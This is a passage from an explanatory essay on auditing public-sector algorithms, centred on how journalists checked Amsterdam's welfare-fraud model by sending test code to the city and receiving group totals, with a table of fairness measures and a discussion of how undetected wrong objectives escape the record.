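A pilot also needs something to compare the model with. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the model and the caseworkers for bias. The Pulitzer Center says caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model. Whichever account is right, running the old and new methods side by side on the same cases gives the clearest comparison.

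A pilot can reveal a wrong objective only if it measures something other than the system's target. Amsterdam measured whether flagged applications were worth investigating. Even a perfect result would not have settled the Participation Council's question of whether the city should use such a model at all. The Turkish chatbot experiment was better designed for this purpose because the researchers counted the practice problems pupils solved and also tested them without AI. A hospital could do the same by piloting a cost score and measuring avoidable admissions among all its patients, including those with low scores.

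### Sending the code to the data

To check Amsterdam's model, journalists needed to know how it had scored real applicants and what investigators then found. The city gave them the model, its code and its documents, but European privacy law prevented it from handing over people's records. They agreed on another method, which Lighthouse Reports believes was the first of its kind:

1. The journalists studied the code and documents and decided what to test.
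2. They wrote the tests and sent them to the city.
3. Officials ran the tests on the real records.
4. The city sent back totals for each group, with no information about individuals.
5. The journalists calculated the results and published the totals with their code.

For each group, the city returned four numbers: people correctly flagged, people wrongly flagged, people correctly left alone and people the model missed. From these, anyone can calculate all the common measures of fairness. The results for the first version of the model show why that matters:

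| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing amiss who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city had chosen the second measure as its standard. The full totals let the journalists test the model against other standards, and for groups the city had not tried to protect. They found that the correction for nationality had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The choice of a fairness measure is part of a system's objective, so the journalists were checking the objective as well as how well the model met it.

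Hospitals and schools hold records that are at least as sensitive, and the same method would suit them. A hospital could repeat the main test of the cost model by reporting the average number of chronic conditions for Black patients and for White patients at each of 100 score levels. It would publish 200 numbers, and no patient's record would leave the hospital. A school district could report how many pupils at each level of a dropout score got tutoring and how many graduated. It would have to leave out very small groups, because a count of one suspended pupil in a village school could reveal who the pupil was.

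The method required the journalists to trust the city not to invent or alter the totals. They saw no sign that it had. But when officials repeated parts of the analysis, the officials could not fully reproduce their own earlier figures, though the conclusions stayed much the same. An auditor could check the results by watching officials run the code, or by adding a few invented records for which the correct results are known.

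This kind of scrutiny also can't recover information that an agency never collected systematically, such as what Wisconsin's schools did about their pupils' dropout scores. Amsterdam cooperated by choice, when it was confident in its model, while Rotterdam withheld the outcomes needed for a similar test. A health service that wanted such scrutiny could require it in its contracts, so that vendors could not block it and hospitals would know in advance which records to keep.

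### The failures nobody has found

The number of rows in the opening table can't show that outsiders are better than officials at finding wrong objectives, because the table contains only systems whose faults became public. Suppose auditors examine 50 systems with wrong objectives and find the fault in 5, while journalists examine 5 such systems and find it in 4. A list of known failures would credit auditors with more discoveries, although they missed 90 per cent of the faults in the systems they examined and journalists missed 20 per cent. Nobody can calculate those rates without knowing how many systems each group examined.

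The missing cases probably also differ from the known ones. People seldom notice help they were never offered, so objectives that harm people by leaving them out are likely to be underrepresented in the table, particularly in health and education.

Some of the best oversight may also be missing from the record. The American agency director who refused to use a child-maltreatment score stopped it before it affected anyone, and the public knows this only because researchers happened to interview the agency's staff. Other managers may have rejected a bad target in a meeting that nobody wrote down. Officials may also have stopped some systems that had good aims. In the Dutch survey, organisations said that 82 of the 141 systems they had ended performed as expected or better, and that they had stopped some of them for reasons such as a lack of staff to develop them further.

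Researchers could directly measure how often each kind of oversight catches a wrong objective. They could train ten models on invented patient records, give four of them a target that does not match the stated purpose, and ask auditors, clinicians and patients' groups to find the four. If each group also reported what information it used, a health service would learn which records to open to each group.
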